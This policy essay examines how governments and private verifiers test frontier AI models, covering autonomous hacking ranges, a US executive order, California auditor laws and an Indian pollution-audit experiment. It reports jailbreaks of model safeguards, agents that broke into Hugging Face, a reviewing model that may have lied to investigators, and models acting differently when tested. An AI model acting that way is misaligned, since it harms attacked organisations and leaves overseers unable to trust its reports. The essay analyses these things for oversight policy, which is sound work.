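Britain and the United States already have public bodies that test AI models. These bodies mostly design and run their own tests, and neither re-certifies developers' results. A company can release its model whatever they find. Still, they have produced some of the best outside evidence about what AI models can do, especially in hacking.

### What the two institutes do

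The British government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. In about two years, its researchers tested more than 30 frontier systems on subjects including hacking, chemistry and biology. They can test a model before release only if the company agrees to share it.

In its latest hacking tests, AISI used models without their usual safeguards. In other work, its staff attack the safeguards themselves. They got past those of every system they tested, but the time needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting past a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models. Both kinds of test are necessary because a model's skill at hacking doesn't determine how easy it is to misuse.

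The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. Much of what it publishes about particular models concerns Chinese ones. NIST lists an agreement for CAISI to help the General Services Administration, a federal purchasing agency, evaluate AI the government is considering buying. A CAISI result could matter a lot there because the agency can decline to buy a model that does badly, though the company could still sell it to everyone else.

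In late 2024 the two institutes, both then called AI Safety Institutes, jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They worked together again in July 2026 on Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

Neither institute gives models a pass or a fail. AISI publishes its findings under its own name, and readers have to work out what those findings mean for the product on sale.

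### The June 2026 order on early access

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order about sharing advanced models with the government before release. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well models can hack, and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

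Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model qualifies, let the government examine it, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will get it early. The government can have access for up to 30 days before the model goes to those partners. If the company then spent a month with its partners before a public launch, officials could see the model two months before the public did. A developer can also offer the government less time, or none.

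The order deals only with hacking and sets up no tests for biological weapons or deception. It also rules out using these provisions to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", which puts the testing program far from the verify-first position on release.

The order doesn't name CAISI. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work, and they only have to consult the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the head of NIST. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, Trump had been due to sign an earlier draft on May 21 but rejected it a few hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. That draft would have given the government up to 90 days and didn't include Commerce in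 the consultation, so Commerce's role was apparently added later. BGR thought some people would object to the 30 days but called a voluntary framework a workable start.

Officials roughly met the deadline. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* on August 3 that a White House official had said the tests were ready. The official didn't immediately explain what they would measure or how the government would report the results. In September, CBS News (2026) found in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House still hadn't published the framework.

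This secrecy is partly justified, because a detailed hacking benchmark could help attackers, and a company that knew the questions could train on them. But the order lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" and doesn't require them to publish anything. The public could be as badly informed as doctors once were about antidepressants. A company could truthfully announce that its model had been through government testing without customers knowing the results.

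The government may also have more influence over releases than the order's wording suggests. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report from July, cites two people who said the administration was deciding which companies and organizations could use the newest models. The administration had also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve releases. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company that depends on the government's goodwill may treat a request as an order. If so, the government was affecting releases without publishing test results that outsiders could use to judge whether it was right.

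### The UK's hacking tests

AISI tests models' hacking ability on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model has to break into by itself. One of them, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, AISI reported. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. These results, from a test that Anthropic had neither written nor run, supported the company's claim that the model was a leap ahead in hacking.

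The number of attempts mattered because a model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 34% chance of failing three times in a row (0.7³). A tester who stopped after three attempts could easily have reported that the model couldn't finish the attack. With ten attempts, the chance of missing the ability falls to about 3%.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* quotes AISI as seeing hacking ability increasingly as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If that's right, a developer could release a model that is very good at hacking without having trained it to hack, and a policy of testing only specialized models would miss it.

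AISI then built a much harder range called Zero Energy, which represents the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, and that the work took five months. The designers of earlier ranges had left a weak route for the model to find, but the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that Zero Energy had no deliberately planted route.

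AISI ran three OpenAI models on it, all with their safeguards against hacking switched off:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The medians are striking, and they are a better guide to GPT-6.2 Astra's performance than its best run, which headlines focused on and which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes out of twelve don't prove that the model always succeeds, because a model with a 78% success rate would have a 5% chance of succeeding all twelve times. But the difference between 78% and 100% matters little to an attacker who can try again for $168.

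Both Astra models also worked in a way that surprised the testers. Besides using known techniques, they formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools. AISI called this "original and experimental security research" and hadn't seen it on its ranges before.

#### The setup error

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI misconfigured the range, giving the models more access to internal systems at the start than it had intended. The models had no passwords, but they were effectively in the position of an attacker who already had a foothold in the network. AISI disclosed the error, and the next version of the range will test separately whether a model can break in from outside and what it can do once inside.

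This limits what the test can establish, because the runs don't show how often either Astra model would have got in from outside. The test still has some value. Real attackers often get a foothold by tricking an employee or buying a stolen password, so the ability to go from there to full control of a hardened network is dangerous in itself.

The range was also easier to attack than a real company in other ways. It had automated defenses but no security staff to watch for intruders and respond to them. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search but fewer ways in.

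The mistake resembles the one in Anthropic's hacking evaluations, where a setup error connected Claude to the open internet. Government testers build the same kind of complicated software as companies and can make similar mistakes. This error made the models look more capable, which OpenAI had no reason to welcome, but a misconfiguration could just as easily have blocked a route the models could have used and produced a false pass.

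#### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level by exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems, or by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. In its November 17 system card, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra met this threshold. It had already given GPT-6 Astra the same rating.

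AISI concluded that its results supported both ratings. Its main conclusion was that the models could carry out a new attack from start to finish. This is mostly convincing, because the target was hardened, nobody had planted a route, and the models did original research to find one. However, the setup error may have let the models skip the first stage of the attack, so it is less clear that they could carry out the whole attack.

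Zero Energy provides much less evidence about flaws in many real-world systems, because it is a single simulated network. A private evaluator had tested that more directly. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes a set of challenges called FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved a challenge in the top category, "Elite". This was a large improvement, but it leaves some doubt about whether GPT-6 Astra could break into many of the best-protected systems. (Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels aren't a reliable guide to what a model finds difficult.)

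AISI therefore confirmed OpenAI's rating and added useful detail, such as the time and cost of a successful attack, but it didn't correct anything. The rating was unfavorable to OpenAI, and results of that kind least need confirming. Checking a company's finding that its model is below a threshold would be harder and more useful.

AISI's method is less suited to confirming reassuring claims about a model. In the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a success shows that a model has an ability, and no later test can undo that. One success is therefore enough for an independent tester to refute a claim that the model lacks the ability, but even a dozen failures wouldn't confirm it. AISI accepts that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or better prompts, and it describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

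#### Whether the test changed the release

OpenAI told *The Guardian* that AISI had tested a pre-launch version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and that the company then released the model with tighter safeguards on risky cybersecurity requests and extra vetting for users seeking broader access. That order of events might suggest that the test led to the restrictions.

There is better evidence that OpenAI was already moving toward tighter safeguards. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* on September 1 that only a limited group of testers would get GPT-6 Astra's full hacking ability. Before that launch, OpenAI had said it couldn't rule out the Critical level and had strengthened its safeguards accordingly. AISI's results may have influenced the details for GPT-6.2 Astra, but no public evidence shows that they changed the decision to release it.

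Customers also can't judge from the published results how safe the released model is, because AISI tested it without the safeguards that the public version has. An outside team would have to attack the released version to find out how well those safeguards stop ordinary users from using the model's hacking ability.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI can test many Chinese models without their developers' permission because the weights are public. This gives it far more freedom than AISI has with an unreleased American model. But by the time CAISI finishes testing, anyone may already have a copy, so its results come too late to have much effect on the release.

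CAISI's first big study, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to dig.watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*, the American models did better on nearly all of them, with the widest gaps in software engineering and hacking. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models were much easier to hijack or prompt into breaking their safety rules, and repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models. It found them more expensive to use, despite DeepSeek's reputation for being cheap.

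Having one tester run every model is an advantage because CAISI could use the same settings and scoring rules for every company. No developer can easily do this for its rivals' models.

The presentation was less neutral. When NIST announced the study, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it made clear that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI belongs to Lutnick's department, which also promotes American industry. That doesn't make the scores wrong, and they deserve more weight than the press release because anyone with enough skill and computing power can download the DeepSeek models and repeat much of the work.

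A later, more restrained study by CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was worse at hacking and software engineering than leading American models, including older ones such as GPT-5. The model's answers were heavily censored in Chinese but not much in English, Spanish or Arabic, so a tester who used only English would have missed the censorship. NIST also reported that Kimi K2 Thinking had 10% as many downloads in its first month as DeepSeek R1 and fewer than 5% as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss. Developers rarely include download figures in a system card, but these figures help a government decide which models deserve its attention.

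In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. It was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had evaluated but was about eight months behind the American frontier overall, as reported in dig.watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In 2025, AISI estimated that models with published weights were six to ten months behind the frontier in hacking, and by early 2026 it found that the gap had narrowed.

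The two institutes don't necessarily disagree, because CAISI's eight-month figure covers many abilities and AISI's estimate covers only hacking. AISI also warned that it couldn't predict from its estimate whether these models would match the later jumps by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The gap, which no single developer is well placed to measure, indicates roughly how long defenders have before anyone can download a model with the abilities that American companies now restrict.

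The joint test of Kimi K3 came at a more useful time. Moonshot released the model on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish its weights by July 27. The institutes made a preliminary assessment of its hacking abilities before the weights were due out, as described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot could still have changed its plan to publish the weights, but neither government had the power to make the company wait.

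CAISI's studies mostly added to what the Chinese developers had reported by testing security and censorship and comparing the models directly with American ones. The finding about DeepSeek's cost came closest to correcting what a developer had reported. None of these studies is known to have changed a release, although they may have affected what governments and companies were willing to buy.

### Access, time and capacity

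Voluntary access can end suddenly, either because a company refuses or because its government intervenes. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI before release. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to ensure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI.

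The administration reversed itself within weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites an October 11 report that American developers could again share models with AISI early. A month later, AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra. If British law had required AISI's verification before release, the September request would have kept new American models out of Britain or forced the government to waive its rule. A country without its own frontier developers can make verification a condition of sale, but it can't guarantee that its verifier will see a model in time.

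Even when testers get working access, they may have it for only a few days. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, and OpenAI published the system card on November 17. At the median time per run, AISI's 12 runs would have taken about 185 hours one after another, nearly twice the 96 hours in four days, so it must have run several at once. Parallel runs are enough for a fast model, but a typical successful run by GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours, which would leave little time in a four-day window to notice a fault, fix it and start again. By comparison, METR had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1.

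Publication took longer than testing. AISI published its results on December 1, two weeks after OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra and more than two months after the card for GPT-6 Astra. Until then, customers who wanted AISI's evidence had to rely on OpenAI's word or on other outside tests, such as Irregular's. AISI could have avoided most of this delay by publishing a one-page summary at launch and the technical report later.

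The institutes also have limited capacity to build new tests. At the median costs, all the successful Zero Energy runs by both Astra models would have cost less than $7,000 in computing. But the range took five months to build, and the first models to succeed reached the top of its scale. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." AISI now needs a harder range to distinguish the next model from these. It also hasn't yet reported results for any other company's models on Zero Energy, so customers can't use it to compare OpenAI's models with Anthropic's or Google's.

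When a model behaves differently because it notices it is being tested, a government's reassuring result could be as misleading as a company's.

More money and staff would help with the shortage of tests, and legal powers of access, like those the European Commission has, would help when companies decline to share their models. Somebody would still need to check the institutes' own work. AISI found and reported its own configuration error, but a verifier whose approval decided whether a product could go on sale would have more to lose by admitting one. A law that gave an institute that power should also let the developer see how the institute ran the test, and require a repeat if either side found a serious mistake.

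## Whether verifiers can be independent of the companies they check

A verifier that a company chooses and pays has a reason to please that company, because it may lose the next contract if its report is harsh. If that reason is strong enough, the verifier will approve almost anything, and re-certification will delay a developer's result while adding hardly any information. Government institutes avoid this problem because taxpayers fund them, but private organizations do much of the outside checking of AI models.

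The best evidence on how bad this can get, and on what helps, comes from pollution auditors in India. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment they ran with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In 1996, Gujarat's High Court ordered plants with a high potential for pollution to submit an annual audit, because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor was supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney smoke, and report to the plant and the regulator.

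Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed a false report. Despite these rules, plants often paid too little for a proper audit. Auditing a textile plant properly, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800), but plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and both auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors were presumably skipping the measurements and writing down acceptable numbers. The regulator thought the reports were useless and barely read them.

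The experiment covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that needed an audit from a private firm. The researchers left 240 of them, chosen at random, under the old system and made four changes for the other 233:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, which covered the work and left a small profit.
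- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also took surprise readings at a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could check whether auditors in both groups reported honestly.

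Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in chimney smoke, compared with 41% in the repeat readings. Auditors also placed 73% of plants just below the limit, where a reading attracts little attention, compared with 19% in the repeat readings. Even if auditors passed every plant that really met the limit, a plant with a clean report had at most a 44% chance of meeting it (41/93), compared with 41% for a plant picked at random. A clean report was therefore almost no evidence that a plant met the limit for this pollutant.

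The figures for all pollutants together, calculated from the paper's estimates, are less extreme but show how much the four changes helped:

| | Old system | After the four changes |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to repeat checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Highest possible chance that a reading reported as within the limit really was | 66% | 92% |

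False reports fell by about 80%, but auditors under the new system still reported 39% of their particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat readings.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others. Most of the improvement was in wastewater, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The likely reason is that the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme cases, so accurate reports changed what plants did only where somebody was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of those against plants just above it.

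The size of the drop also depends on a few very high readings. Capping the top 1% reduces the drop to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

### What the experiment can and can't separate

Every plant under the new system got all the changes at once, so lawmakers can't learn from the experiment how much random assignment, central payment or repeat checks would achieve alone. The sample was too small to test each change separately.

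The bonuses are a partial exception because they started a year after the other changes. When they began, reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to plants under the old system, which suggests that the bonuses made auditors more honest. But the researchers had no comparison group with the first three changes and no bonus, so something else that year could explain the jump. There is also tentative evidence that the repeat checks helped. Auditors became more accurate at old-system plants after one of their readings at such a plant had recently been repeated, even though nobody had told them that repeat checks were possible there.

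The design is much better at ruling out the possibility that the new system attracted more honest firms. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that its readings were about 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new system. The terms of the job mattered a great deal, so screening verifiers for good character probably isn't enough.

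In theory, the changes also depend on each other. If a regulator only raises the fee, auditors can keep the extra money and still skip the work. If it only repeats some readings, a plant can still reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again. If it only assigns auditors, and the fee doesn't cover the measurements, auditors still have a reason to invent them. A government that copied only one change couldn't count on an improvement close to 80%.

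### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

Like Gujarat's old auditors, AI evaluators depend on the companies they check, though nobody has shown that any AI evaluator invents results as those auditors did. One investigation in 2026 made this dependence unusually clear.

That July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the attack peaked from July 11 to 13, and OpenAI discovered on July 20 that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI then let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, study the agents' behavior at its offices for six days, under terms described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

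METR took no payment, as is its standard policy, but it used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an entire audit at their lightest level costs about that much. Stan (2026) drew attention to these credits in *California is deciding who may verify AI*. They are a subsidy, but METR can't pay salaries with them, and they probably threaten its independence less than its need for access does.

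OpenAI set the inquiry's scope. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the agreement left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, and how good the company's own investigation was. OpenAI arguably had the most to lose on these questions. The inquiry also didn't cover the claims in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The company engaged advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate that report's key findings.

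OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't public. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version of the report had more than 100. METR paraphrased some of the others. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also edited some of the report's emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI.

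METR explains in a footnote that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that it worried about discouraging them from inviting outsiders in future. It says these concerns "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its substantive claims. This is a much milder form of the problem in Gujarat. An evaluator that depends on being invited back has a reason to soften its language, even if it would never change a number.

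The investigators also depended on OpenAI's technology. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and little time, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. Using another developer's model would have avoided this conflict, but OpenAI might well have refused to let a competitor process its transcripts.

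Other evidence suggests that verifiers can be independent. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but after the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them back twice and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. METR also openly criticized Anthropic's August risk report, even though Anthropic could have vetoed the review. METR's reputation is worth more to it than any one company's goodwill, at least for now. Duflo and colleagues agree that reputation works better in a market with few auditors, but add that recent American history suggests reputation isn't enough without oversight.

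A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the report *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wanted OpenAI to offer "NTSB-level access and editorial independence". The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American plane crashes and doesn't need the airline's permission. If AI investigators had the same legal right of entry, they would have much less reason to worry about whether a company would let them back in.

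A right of entry wouldn't stop evaluators from being tempted by jobs at the companies they check. People already move between developers and the groups that argue for checking them, as Brundage and one of the Carnegie authors did. Such moves can be useful, because somebody who has run a developer's tests knows where the weak points are. But an evaluator who hopes to join a developer has a reason not to embarrass it, even if the evaluator's current employer is completely independent. Nobody seems to have measured how often this affects findings.

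### California's rules for verifiers

California has made the most detailed attempt so far to write rules for AI verifiers. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that the governor signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on September 9.

SB 813 creates an official status for "independent verification organizations". According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must publish its criteria and write procedures for applications, suspensions and terminations by January 1, 2028. Stan writes that the state has to certify the organizations by that date, but under the bill's text the first approvals could come later.

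A verifier may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings. It must also stay free of the company's control and report relevant changes in its funding every year. Using these verifiers is voluntary, and a court doesn't have to treat their audits as decisive.

The original version of California's SB 813 would have given companies a much stronger incentive to choose a lenient verifier. BillTrack50's *CA SB813* describes a plan for the attorney general to appoint private organizations, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models. According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, certification might have protected developers from liability when a model caused harm. A company could then have saved a great deal of money by choosing a lenient certifier.

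AB 1405 deals with auditors more broadly. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the same agency must open a public registry by January 1, 2029, and from then on nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. Covered audits concern compliance with state law, so an evaluator that only tests a model's knowledge of virology might not have to register.

The law bars an auditor from having a financial or business tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though its ordinary fee doesn't count. The auditor may not audit its own work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a significant role at the company in the matter under audit. Its staff may not look for a job at the company during the audit. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead.

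An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it. The most obvious gap in the law is that legislators dropped this rule, so an auditor can sign a favorable report and start negotiating for a job with the company the next day.

Another weakness of AB 1405 is that the auditor gives its report to the company, and nobody has to publish it or send it to the state. The agency can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the registry, but few people will see a bad report and be able to complain. Complaints may be most likely to come from the auditor's own employees, whom the law protects if they report misconduct.

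An opponent from the California Chamber of Commerce also warned that a registry without clear standards "will breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing. She had a point, because auditors must display their registration number in advertisements, while the statement that registration isn't an endorsement appears on the agency's website, where customers are less likely to see it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* analysis describes the registry as preparation for audits that a future law might require. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum predicts in MLex (2026) that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit".

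If California does make audits compulsory, its current rules will look uncomfortably like the ones that failed in Gujarat:

| | Gujarat before the experiment | Gujarat after the four changes | California's two laws | Hugging Face inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the verifier? | The plant | Researchers, at random | The company | OpenAI |
| Who pays? | The plant, often less than the work costs | A central pool, at a flat rate | The company, at market rates | No fee; OpenAI supplied credits |
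| Who repeats the work? | Nobody routinely | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | Nobody routinely | Nobody under the published terms |
| What does accuracy earn? | Nothing | A bonus in the second year | Nothing | A better reputation |
| What is the penalty for a false report? | Loss of certificate | Loss of certificate | Loss of registration or official status | Damage to reputation |

California's ban on paying for a particular result is sensible, but it doesn't stop a company from hiring a different auditor the next year. The state can still improve on this, and repeating a random sample of audits would be a good start. AB 1405 lets the agency adopt further standards of independence, and SB 813 requires it to consult working groups before setting its criteria. Those groups must include engineers from competing AI companies, who may quickly spot an easy test of a rival's model but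 share an interest in keeping the standards lenient.

### Anthropic's draft and the value of a license

In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the draft would not require evaluators to be licensed, and that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. The FRONTIER Act and the earlier Great American AI Act both provide for licensed verifiers, so the draft would be looser than either on licensing. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic said it would rewrite that wording, so the effect on California's rules is unclear.

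Some decent arguments favor doing without licenses. Good evaluators are scarce, and a university group or small nonprofit could start work without waiting for an agency to write rules. Licensing can also protect established firms from new competitors. And Gujarat's earlier auditors were all certified but still filed false reports.

But a license gives a verifier something to lose. Duflo and colleagues think auditors may have become more honest partly because the repeat checks made them more likely to lose their certificate or their place in the program if they cheated. If they are right, a license is close to useless unless somebody checks the verifiers' work. Without licenses, a government that caught a verifier approving bad results would need another way to keep it out of the market, and the simplest would be a public list of verifiers whose reports no longer count.

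### One public verifier or several private ones

A single public verifier would stop companies from shopping around for a pass, because there would be no other verifier to try. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of five private verifiers has an independent 20% chance of passing a model that should fail. A company that can try all five and publish only the best result has a 67% chance of getting a pass (1 − 0.8⁵). Assigning the company one of the five at random would also reduce that chance to 20%, provided the company couldn't hide the result and ask for another.

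If there is only one verifier, its mistakes affect everybody. Suppose each verifier has a 10% chance of using a method that completely misses some kind of danger. With one central verifier, there is a 10% chance that every model with that danger gets through. Five verifiers with different methods would almost never all miss it, but there is a 41% chance that at least one of them would (1 − 0.9⁵). If each model goes to only one of the five, and a single bad release is enough to cause a pandemic, splitting the work among five verifiers is riskier than giving it all to one.

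Having several verifiers is safer than having one only if more than one checks the same model. If two check it, either can object, and their errors are independent, the chance that both miss the danger falls to 1%. In practice the chance would be higher, because verifiers use many of the same benchmarks and rely on the same developer for information.

A public verifier is also exposed to politics, as the White House's September request to withhold models from Britain's institute showed. In Gujarat, the court turned to private auditors because public inspections weren't working. The European Union has tried to spread this risk by appointing 60 independent experts, as Stan notes, but advisers to a regulator don't replace staff who can run tests.

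The strongest practical argument against a single body is its limited capacity. The UK's AI Security Institute needed five months to build one hacking range, and testing for biological weapons or deception takes different specialists. SecureBio, Irregular and METR already have some of these specialists. But a private market can also have too few verifiers. If only two organizations can test a model properly for biological risks, assigning them at random does little to keep them independent, and a regulator will hesitate to disqualify either one.

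The best arrangement is probably a mixture, as in the experiment. A public body would assign private verifiers and pay them from a levy on developers, and a different organization would repeat some of their work. If five developers each paid $2 million a year, the levy could fund 16 to 33 audits a year at Brundage and colleagues' lightest level, or at most ten at the next level up. Verifiers need time to learn a developer's systems, so each assignment should last more than a year, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for financial auditors.

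Repeat checks should be easier for AI than for pollution, because a saved copy of a model stays the same while a factory's emissions change from week to week. A second verifier can therefore run the same test on the same model. Bonuses for accuracy would be harder to apply to AI. They could work for test scores, but a second check can't establish whether a verifier was right to call the risk of catastrophe "low".

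For those harder judgments, a regulator could test verifiers by planting problems for them to find. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012), which recommends secretly changing something and seeing whether the inspector reports it. An AI regulator could slip a false entry into a set of logs, or train a model to hide a dangerous ability, and see which verifiers noticed.

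## What waiting for verification costs

Assigning verifiers at random, repeating their tests and planting problems for them to find would make checks more reliable, but also slower. If a safe model's release has to wait for the check, people can't use it in the meantime. Whether the delay is worth it depends mostly on whether anyone can stop the harm from an unsafe model once it starts.

### When waiting pays

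Suppose a developer reports that its new model is safe enough to release. It can hold the model until a verifier has checked the report, or release it now and withdraw it if the verifier finds a problem. Four numbers describe the situation:

- *p* is the chance that the report is wrong and the model is dangerous.
- *s* is the chance that the verifier catches a wrong report (called *c* in the earlier formula for verifying first).
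- *D* is the number of weeks the check takes. (In the earlier formula, *D* stood for the whole cost of waiting.)
- *B* is the benefit a sound model produces each week.

Take first a harm of size *H* that happens at release and that nobody can undo. As in the earlier formula, waiting saves *p* × *s* × *H* on average. It costs *D* weeks of benefits whenever the model was sound, so waiting is better when

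*p* × *s* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *D* × *B*.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 5% of reports are wrong, the verifier catches 80% of those, and the check takes six weeks. If a sound model produces one unit of benefit a week and releasing an unsound one does *H* units of harm, waiting prevents an average of 0.04 × *H* units of harm per model and forgoes 0.95 × 6 = 5.7 units of benefit. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if *H* exceeds 142.5, or about two years and nine months of a sound model's benefits.

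That is a high threshold, but some harms would exceed it. If the model is worth $100 million a week, *H* must exceed $14.25 billion to justify a six-week wait. A pandemic could cost trillions, but *H* is an average over all dangerous models, most of which would never cause one. If one in a thousand led to a pandemic costing $10 trillion, *H* would be $10 billion. A six-week wait would then cost more than it saved, but a four-week wait would be worth it because *H* would only have to exceed $9.5 billion.

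Now suppose that a dangerous model does harm gradually, at a rate of *h* a week, and that withdrawing it stops the harm. A model that helps with ordinary online fraud is roughly like this. Waiting is then better when

*p* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *B*.

With the same numbers, *h* must exceed 19 for waiting to be worthwhile, whether the check takes a day or a year. Each week of waiting prevents *p* × *h* of expected harm and gives up (1 − *p*) × *B* of expected benefit. A longer check increases both totals in the same proportion, so the threshold for *h* doesn't change.

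The verifier's accuracy doesn't affect the choice either. Waiting prevents *D* weeks of harm even if the verifier misses the problem, because the model still goes on sale *D* weeks later than it would have. (This assumes that a newer model replaces it on the same date whether or not its release is delayed.) The choice therefore depends on whether an unchecked model does more good than harm in an average week. If it does, even a very quick check isn't worth waiting for.

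### What the calculation leaves out

The most important omission is probably deterrence. A developer that expects a check has a reason to test more carefully, which lowers *p*. A later audit can have this effect too, but a company may fear a blocked launch more than a withdrawal that might never come. Some developers might instead take less care because they expect the verifier to find their mistakes.

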